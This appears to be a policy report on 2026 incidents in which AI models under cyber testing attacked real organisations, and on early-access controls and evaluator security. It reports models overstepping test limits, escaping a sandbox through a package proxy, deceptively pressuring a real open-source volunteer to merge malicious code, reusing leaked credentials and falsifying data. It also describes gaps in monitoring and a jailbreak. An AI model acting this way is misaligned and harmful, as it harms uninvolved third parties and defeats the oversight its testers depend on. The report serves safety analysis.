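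At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on. The open connection made the harm possible, but a more careful model would have stopped.

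### One contractor, four developers

Irregular tests models for several leading developers, and its mistake affected at least four of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI model was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop, and that case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

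Meta's case first came out through unnamed sources. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann), they said that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet because of an error in the test setup, and one of them said that the model had changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August but has not named the victim. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

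The Wall Street Journal made Google's case public in September, and Google confirmed it. During a test by Irregular in May, Gemini had entered three companies' systems, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public repositories (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test. Google also said Gemini had stopped itself each time and that the company had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)).

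That is a generous reading, since Gemini had already entered three companies' systems without permission before it stopped. Reports differ on why it stopped. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* said Gemini stopped because it had recognised that the companies were real, while Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* said it stopped because it had confirmed that it could get in. Only the first reason would show good judgment. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Google may not have known about the intrusions for two months.

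It is unclear whether the Meta and Google models were unreleased at the time. Google has not said which Gemini model was involved. Irregular mostly tests models before their release, but it usually also runs a second model for comparison, which may already be public.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, missing a little-known website with the same name. Models attacked outside systems in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular argues that this made the attacks hard to spot, because the records of a hacking test are already full of suspicious activity.

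This account leaves out a lot. Anthropic's incidents arose in four different exercises, and the shared name explains only one of them. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done so when The Record covered the post in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Google's case came out later. Security experts complained to The Record that the post raised more questions than it answered, and Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. A rate of one in 10,000 is hard to interpret without the number of simulations, and Irregular typically runs thousands for each set of tests.

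The companies whose systems the models entered had never agreed to take part in a test. According to The Record, it is an open question who must pay for the damage and how soon a developer must tell the victims.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident in late July had a different cause. AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet to learn what a capable attacker, who would be online, could do with them. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, both settings had been common practice in tests of advanced models.

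AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected users at the time, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

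In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a project volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that this was the clearest example AISI had seen of a model using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

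AISI found no real-world harm, but some of the agents' actions had limited effects, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what they had left there. It admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and only because someone was alert. Another person who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI responded much faster than Anthropic, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, as there was no monitoring of the test itself.

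Some of the instructions were faulty and led the agent to think the exercise had no permitted solution. That may have pushed it to go outside the test, though it also did so in some runs with correct instructions. AISI said it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic's July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI had ten in 122, or about one in 12. This gap overstates any difference in care between the two. Every AISI run was online by design, more than a third used the worst-behaved model, and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run made others more likely.

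### Would it have happened without outside testers?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July during the company's own testing. OpenAI had sealed its test environment, but the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with the cases at Meta and Anthropic, where configuration errors had left the connection open. The escape that took the most skill, and that would be hardest to prevent, therefore happened without an outside tester, so a developer that kept all its cyber tests in-house would still face that danger.

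Another difference Anthropic stressed was that it had found its incidents through its own review before the victims noticed anything. That reflects well on the review, but it did little for a company whose data a model had taken months earlier.

Outside testing added some risk of its own. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the internet connection, but neither did. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, and later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its search of 481 million records, many from its own systems, found four serious incidents, all in environments that Irregular had built. Models also exploited isolation faults in Anthropic's in-house tests, but did not compromise anything outside.

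Several developers also relied on the same contractor, so a single error affected them all. Because developers want results fast, Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which leaves little time to check whether a company invented for a test actually exists.

Most of the danger seems to come from giving a capable agent a hacking task with its classifiers off, whoever runs the test. Anthropic later ran the classifiers from its released models on the records of the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked each one. Whether the model has been released seems to matter much less. Irregular said that the website in its main scenario lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily exploit it, so a released model with its classifiers off could have done similar damage.

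If developers stopped using outside testers, they would have to run these exercises themselves or give them up. Running them in-house would remove the misunderstandings between companies, but would still involve running the agents. Giving them up would leave developers knowing less about what their models can do before they sell them.

### The halt, and the new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. In-house tests resumed after a short pause, and outside evaluators were testing pre-release models again by 31 August, so their tests stopped for at most 39 days. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

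The halt did not prevent AISI's incident, which began two days later. Anthropic has said the outside pause covered pre-release models, and it may not have counted Mythos 5 as one, since selected users already had it. It is not known whether Anthropic had warned AISI by then. Anthropic did not notify Irregular until 27 July.

Nobody has said publicly which evaluations the halt delayed or cancelled, so it is hard to know what safety information was lost. Outside evaluators had only about a week with some earlier Claude models, so a five-week pause could easily have made one of them miss its whole period of access to a new model. AISI also stopped its related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, and it has not said for how long.

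Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the tests offline by default, confirm that each exercise has a solution, state the limits in the instructions and monitor every run live. AISI will connect a test to the internet only if someone has justified the connection. Irregular plans to document each test's setup with its customers and to check the made-up names again before every run.

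Written limits alone would probably not have been enough. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to attack only the named targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. A limit at the top of the instructions could be hundreds of steps back when the model is about to attack a target that wasn't named.

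Keeping tests offline should prevent most accidents like those at Irregular, but it makes the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some exercises need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and an offline test may underestimate how much a model could help them. Anthropic's rules allow exceptions if the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

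The new rules apply to evaluations, but some partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for their own defensive work. Anthropic was still writing the rules for these partners at the end of August.

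## Governments and selected companies as early users

Anthropic chose the partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Since June 2026, the US government has also had a say in choosing such partners, and it wants to see the strongest models before the partners do.

### What the June order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, sets out a voluntary process for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability and on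 a threshold that officials set.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) instead described them as a review before public release.

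The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions. Thirty days include about 21 working days, slightly more than the minimum the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. That may be enough time to test a model, but it is little time to fix the flaws the model finds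 in government systems.

The order makes government access "subject to appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how officials may use the model and what they may disclose. It leaves the rules themselves to a later framework. It doesn't specify how many officials may use a model, on whose computers, or whether an agency may keep what the model produces. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency would have to sue under some other law.

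Under another clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only how officials may interpret that section. They keep their powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### The ban on foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

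Anthropic was the source for the order's wording, but the order almost certainly existed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

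The ban covered foreigners inside the United States because it was an export control. Under US law, giving a foreigner in the country access to controlled technology can count as exporting it, which is called a "deemed export". The ban on exporting the model therefore applied to foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

The reason for the ban is less certain. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the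 much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic wanted that result, but others were also sceptical of the ban. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Between those dates, selected users could use the more dangerous version while the public still couldn't use the safer one. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests.

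The classifier had nothing to do with nationality, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign access. Officials may have been worried about the jailbreak all along and used export law because it let them act quickly.

In the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered significant computing power and staff to help with the tests. Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, but its newest models had been off the market for more than two weeks, so it was in a poor position to refuse. Davis Wright Tremaine had wondered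 whether the government would use the voluntary review to extract concessions from developers, and export law gave the government a stronger way to do that.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day some organisations regained access to Mythos 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. AsiaOne reported that the administration had to approve the roughly 20 customers, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it did so one by one. OpenAI's wording could mean either that it told officials who had access or that it let them decide. Since the preview was the government's idea, approval seems more likely.

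CAISI had evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) judged that the approved list went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. The order lets developers and the government choose partners together only for covered models, and officials had until 1 August to develop the benchmark for identifying those models. The government was therefore choosing users before the rules for doing so were finished.

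OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release, but said it shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from customers and defenders who needed them. OpenAI also loses sales while a release is delayed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the model, with no law or oversight.

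The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It says only that early access should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate section directs CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. These organizations need the help, but logins are also relatively easy to steal from a small hospital with few security staff.

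The choice was hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI did not name its 20 or so customers when it announced the preview. Anthropic described the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back only as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". At the end of June it was still working with the US government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Anthropic had chosen these partners itself, but they still had to wait for the government.

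Developers have some influence over the list. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that companies that engage early may be able to shape the networks of trusted partners. This gives developers a good reason to volunteer, but it could also let the largest ones favour their own customers.

### Rules that few people have read

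The framework was supposed to settle these questions. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and briefed invited companies on 4 August. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials said at the meeting they would not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September.

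One known detail is an exemption for lower-cost "open" models, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported after the briefing. This should spare many small developers from the review. But a developer can't be sure whether its model is exempt without reading the rule, and the White House mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings.

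More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest developers, who know the rules, while everyone else has to guess (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Companies that were not briefed may also decline a review they know little about, leaving the government with less information than it wanted.

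There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry American officials most. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on choosing partners and protecting a developer's model. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the insider-risk and cybersecurity protections are adequate, or whether agencies have to report a leak.

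The one-page White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and that the White House set further dates for controls and board meetings. Neither the accord nor these deadlines cover how early users are chosen, although auditors may need early access themselves.

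### Britain has to wait

In June, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was treated much like the American reviewers. Anthropic said that both AISI and the US government had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But AISI at first had no access to Mythos 5.1, and it said that no one else outside the United States did either.

The cause became public on 24 September. The White House had asked for the American review to come first. The stated reason was to secure US systems before sharing the model with others. AISI regained access in October.

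The request fits the June order, which puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners" but doesn't say whether a foreign government institute is one of them. It also makes some sense as a security measure, because if a model can find serious flaws in American networks, each extra organisation that has it before those flaws are fixed adds some risk. AISI's tests in July, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets online, would have been another reason for caution, but they were not the reason given.

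British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and they would face the same attackers if the model leaked. If an American agency finds a flaw in Windows and gets it repaired, both countries are protected, but the search for flaws in systems used only in Britain has to wait until someone there is given access to the model.

The delay also weakens independent testing. A wait of a few weeks can use up all the time AISI would have had before a release. If AISI starts after the Americans have finished, the developer may already have decided to release the model. While AISI waits, the only government testing the model is the US government, which also buys AI systems, promotes its own AI industry and might want to use the model against other countries. A second government with different interests could catch problems the first missed or preferred not to mention.

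AISI's access had always depended on a developer's willingness to share, but in this case the developer's willingness was not enough. AISI now has to maintain good relations with the US government as well as with the companies whose models it tests.

### Misuse by people on the list

None of the controls on leaks would stop an invited user from exploiting legitimate access. Some of the facts behind this worry are well documented, but the claim that invited users abuse their access is mostly conjecture.

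The most serious possibility is that a government agency receives a model for a safety review and uses it to prepare attacks. The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and the agency's job includes breaking into foreign networks. If NSA staff used a new model to find an unknown flaw, they could have it fixed or keep it secret for spying. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find flaws and coordinate repairs, but the order's section on early access does not require reviewers to report the flaws they find. The unpublished framework may contain such a rule.

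The NSA built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, around a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Although no AI model was involved, the episode shows that an agency can have a reason to leave a flaw unfixed and can then lose control of the attack it built.

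The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that part of the government wanted fewer limits than the developer would accept, which makes the missing rules on use more important. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to let it power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. This was an open argument over contract terms and doesn't show that any official misused a model received for testing, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that danger.

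The dispute also raises suspicions of favouritism. The government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's models while Anthropic was suing it, but only asked OpenAI to limit a comparable release. The cases differed, though, because Anthropic had already released its models and Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government also kept OpenAI's model from most customers, and it would have had little reason to do so if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. The evidence fits hasty policy at least as well as revenge. Still, officials who approve customers one by one, without published criteria, could favour their friends without outsiders being able to tell.

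Selected companies get a head start because they can use a model before their competitors can. A security company such as CrowdStrike, one of Anthropic's early partners, could use the extra weeks to improve its products, and a bank such as JPMorganChase could repair its systems before its rivals knew what to look for. The financial value of this head start is harder to estimate. OpenAI's first 20 or so customers had GPT-5.6 Sol for only a few weeks, and without their names, outsiders can't compare them with competitors that had to wait.

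Some of this advantage is hard to avoid, because many of the organisations best placed to fix widely used software are large companies. A partner misuses early access if it breaks the terms, for example by searching a competitor's product for flaws without permission. A partner could also follow the terms and still gain unfairly, if the government or the developer chose it for its connections over a rival with a greater need.

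Testers can also abuse their position by softening their findings so that the developer invites them back. This is hard to detect because readers don't see the criticism a tester left out. OpenAI's agreements also require evaluators to get its approval before publishing. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it reported that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have been right, but readers got their judgment from Anthropic, in a post that also promised the government computing power for its testing. CAISI's parent department had just lifted the ban, so it also had an interest in the safeguards looking adequate.

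AISI's recent work with OpenAI is more reassuring. Its September report on GPT-6 Astra's supply chain attacks was bad publicity for a model OpenAI had just started selling, but AISI kept its access. By December, it had tested another of the company's unreleased models.

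## Controls on early access and what they cost the testers

Developers can do a good deal to prevent leaks from early access, but many of the safeguards also make it harder to test a model well. Of the two January 2026 papers on outside access, the one by Charnock and colleagues covers security in more detail and groups the safeguards as technical, legal and physical.

Its main technical proposal is structured access. Evaluators use an API that gives them more access than customers get, such as a view of some of the model's internal calculations, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This guards against a leak like LLaMA's, where outsiders had the files. It doesn't stop a tester from misusing a helpful-only model, because misuse requires only the model's answers. A tester who can see the probabilities behind those answers can also sometimes work out secret details of the model's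 size and design.

### Keys, limits and logs

If every tester has a personal credential, the developer can cancel one without cutting off everyone else. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that shut off automatically. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper about evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, Charnock, Williams and colleagues also suggest two-factor login and time limits on each session. They note that leaked keys can stay valid for months, which an expiry date would prevent. A developer can also tie a key to one computer or network, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

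These measures inconvenience testers who run automated tests. A large test may use dozens of rented machines with changing network addresses, and a session limit can interrupt a simulated attack that takes more than a day.

A tester's login should also give access only to the models they are supposed to test, a practice security engineers call least privilege. This hinders testers little, except that they must wait for permission when a finding makes another version worth testing.

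Usage limits reduce the damage from a shared or stolen key by capping the number of requests. The Sora artists averaged about six requests a day each, while the protest page produced 217 videos in about three hours. If the page used a single token, a cap of 50 a day would probably have stopped it within an hour. That cap would also have stopped a filmmaker who needed hundreds of attempts to get one usable clip.

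A low cap on runs can keep safety evaluators from seeing the behaviour they are looking for. Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo Research's 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester allowed 500 runs would have a 43% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 1,760 runs.

Logs record who used which model and when, and often the prompts and answers. They help the developer catch misuse by invited users and end access leaks sooner, provided they are complete and somebody checks them. In March 2026, METR found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, which made the monitoring much less likely to cover it. Logs of outside testers' requests could have similar gaps.

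### Marked copies and secure rooms

A developer can give each tester a copy of a confidential document with a few words changed. If a passage appears in the press, the developer can tell whose copy it came from. Hidden marks in a model's videos or text can likewise identify the source of an output.

Marking discourages disclosure leaks by people who want to stay anonymous. It would not have deterred the Sora artists, who leaked under their own names. Honest testers usually lose little, though some methods mark text by slightly changing the model's choice of words, so the evaluator tests a slightly altered model. Marks also expose a tester who gives a journalist evidence of real danger just as easily as one who leaks a launch date for money.

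A secure room gives the developer much more control. Evaluators come to its offices, use its computers and take nothing away without permission. In American patent cases, lawyers already inspect source code on the owner's machines, without copying it, and the owner logs every visit. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can safely show outsiders more in person, partly because no one has to send credentials over the internet.

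METR has twice worked on site at an AI developer. In March, one employee spent three weeks testing at Anthropic, which fixed one of the faults within 24 hours. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned for two days but took six. Even on site, they clearly did not have all the access they needed, because they could not query the model involved. They also relied on often unreliable AI agents to help analyse 1.2 million message board entries, an analysis that cost about $400,000 in API credits.

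Evaluators who work among a developer's staff also overhear things. The September paper therefore suggests a cooling-off period before they can join a competitor, similar to the one-year ban on some senior US bank examiners working for banks they have supervised. That is a lot to ask in a field with so few experts, especially when a developer's own employees may go straight to a rival.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material on site to only part of the audit team, and having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Auditors who don't see the material would have to rely on a colleague's or an AI system's account of evidence they can't check.

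### Isolated tests and contractor audits

An isolated test environment is meant to stop the model itself from attacking outsiders. Complete isolation is difficult because the test machines usually need some way to get software. OpenAI's models escaped in July through a package proxy, a server that fetches software for machines without their own internet connection.

Isolation also protects credentials. In AISI's online tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's model had left in public view, according to OpenAI. But isolation makes tests less realistic, and the tester has to install every tool the model might need in advance, which can use up much of a one-week access period.

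Auditing a contractor's access means checking who has a login, whether they still need it, and what it opens. In the Mythos case, the last check would have mattered most. The developer can do part of the audit itself by testing whether a contractor's login opens models it shouldn't. A fuller audit takes up the contractor's time and may endanger other clients' secrets. Irregular, for example, works for several competing developers, so an inspector from one could come across another's unreleased model.

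### Fewer testers, less time

Inviting fewer people makes a leak less likely. If each tester independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% with 300 testers and 2% with 20. The real odds are unknown, and people who leak together, like the Sora group, don't act independently. However, a smaller group has less expertise and speaks fewer languages, so it will miss some faults that a larger group would find.

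A shorter access period gives a thief or a disgruntled tester less time, but it also gives evaluators less time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could partly make up for this by letting evaluators see the probabilities behind the model's answers. Evaluators can then learn from a few requests what would otherwise take many. This creates a different security risk, because the probabilities can also reveal the model's design.

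### Confidentiality agreements

Confidentiality agreements are mainly meant to prevent disclosure leaks, and they work only on people who have signed and have something to lose.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 also require evaluators to set up and enforce security procedures that minimise unauthorised use of confidential information. Under one excerpt, an evaluator ordered by a court to disclose information must seek confidential treatment for it and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings, which may be expensive for a small non-profit.

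The same excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality for non-commercial research on the public version. An evaluator who finds a fault before launch can therefore look for it again in the released model and publish that result. This is useful, but the evaluator has to do the work twice, and the public is warned only after the model is released.

### Would these controls have stopped the two leaks?

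The table below gives the likely effect of each control on the Sora and Mythos leaks. The Mythos column assumes the group's own account is accurate.

| Control | Sora, November 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key tied to a device or network | Prevented the page as built | Perhaps limited use to the contractor's worker |
| Login limited to assigned models | Nothing | Prevented |
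| Usage limit | Shortened | Probably nothing |
| Logs that someone checks | Shortened | Shortened |
| Marked outputs or documents | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Secure room | Prevented | Probably prevented |
| Isolated test environment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Audit of contractors' access | Nothing | Prevented, if it tested what the login opened |
| Fewer testers | Made it less likely | Nothing, if the worker kept the login |
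| Shorter access | Prevented, if it had ended before the protest | Probably nothing |
| Confidentiality agreement | Nothing | Probably nothing |

The Sora page sent its requests from Hugging Face's computers, so OpenAI could have blocked it by accepting tokens only from the testers' own networks. A determined tester could have got around this by relaying strangers' requests through a home computer. Letting testers use Sora only in a secure room at OpenAI's offices would have prevented both, but bringing in 300 artists from over 60 countries would probably have been impractical.

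The Sora leak happened even though at least one tester in the programme had signed a confidentiality agreement. The Mythos case required a much more ordinary control, a check on whether the worker's login was allowed to open that model. This check would have barely inconvenienced honest testers.

### How good is the evidence?

Charnock and colleagues report no test of whether their safeguards work, and rely on security standards and practice in other industries. Brundage and colleagues also draw on other industries, noting that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They also call for research and trials, because the two highest of their four audit levels are not yet feasible.

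The comparison is fairly convincing for documents, but a model can also do things for whoever is using it. A bank inspector who copies a ledger has stolen information, while a tester with an unguarded copy of Mythos could produce new attacks every day. The known leaks also don't show how well the controls work, because nobody knows how many other leaks the controls prevented.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit systems that developers could build and those they have put in place.

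The published rules don't fill this gap. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described its members' practices for secure outside assessments and said to use them "where appropriate". OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it gives outsiders deeper access only when a test needs it, and then requires "strict security measures", which it did not list.

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI promised to review how it handles isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic and AISI published firmer rules that summer, mostly on keeping tests offline and monitoring them. Those rules should prevent accidents, but they would have done little to stop a contractor's worker who gave friends access. For government reviewers, the June executive order left the details to a framework that officials then kept secret.

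### What the developer can see and block

The prompt logs that protect a developer can ruin an evaluator's test. Evaluators keep some questions secret so that nobody can train a model to answer them. A developer that stores every prompt has those questions, and its staff might use them in training, even by accident. The next model would then score well without being any more capable or safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that access arrangements therefore have to protect both sides' secrets.

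OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. This helps keep test questions private, but it also removes the record the developer would need to investigate a leak like the Mythos one. Developers have the most reason to check requests to a model without safeguards, but the evaluators using such a model may also have the strongest case for privacy.

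A developer's right to approve publications threatens evaluators' independence even if the developer rarely uses it, because evaluators may leave out findings they expect the developer to reject. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical reports have come out after such checks. But the contract terms are confidential, so an evaluator may not be free to explain why a report lacks detail.

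Tight limits on access also affect what testers can conclude. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under control. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its three days with Astra a few months later supported its warning.

Official standards for evaluators are still developing. In mid-2026 the European Commission was asking experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. As AISI summarises it, evaluators should withhold only sensitive details, such as jailbreaks or questions about weapons, that could help attackers or spoil later tests. This would protect the public while still letting evaluators share findings that embarrass the developer.

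### Compromises on offer

The most promising compromise is to agree on publication rights before the test starts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that a developer could remove security details, legally privileged material and commercial or third-party secrets from a report, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues, in their September paper, would also leave editorial control with the evaluators and have them state whether any cuts affect their conclusions.

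METR has worked under very different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, although the report does not mark every omission. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

Some developers may want an exit clause that would let them block publication of the findings, so that the public would learn only that a test had taken place. According to the September paper, this might persuade reluctant developers to take part. It would also let them hide the results that outsiders most need, so it seems unwise except perhaps for a first trial.

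Disclosure after a fixed delay would give the developer time to repair a fault without letting it suppress the finding. Security researchers often allow a company about 90 days before they publish a software flaw. The two-year limit in one of OpenAI's contract excerpts is a much weaker version of this. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months, so a finding could easily come out after the model was obsolete. A shorter delay would suit most faults, except for details that would still help an attacker.

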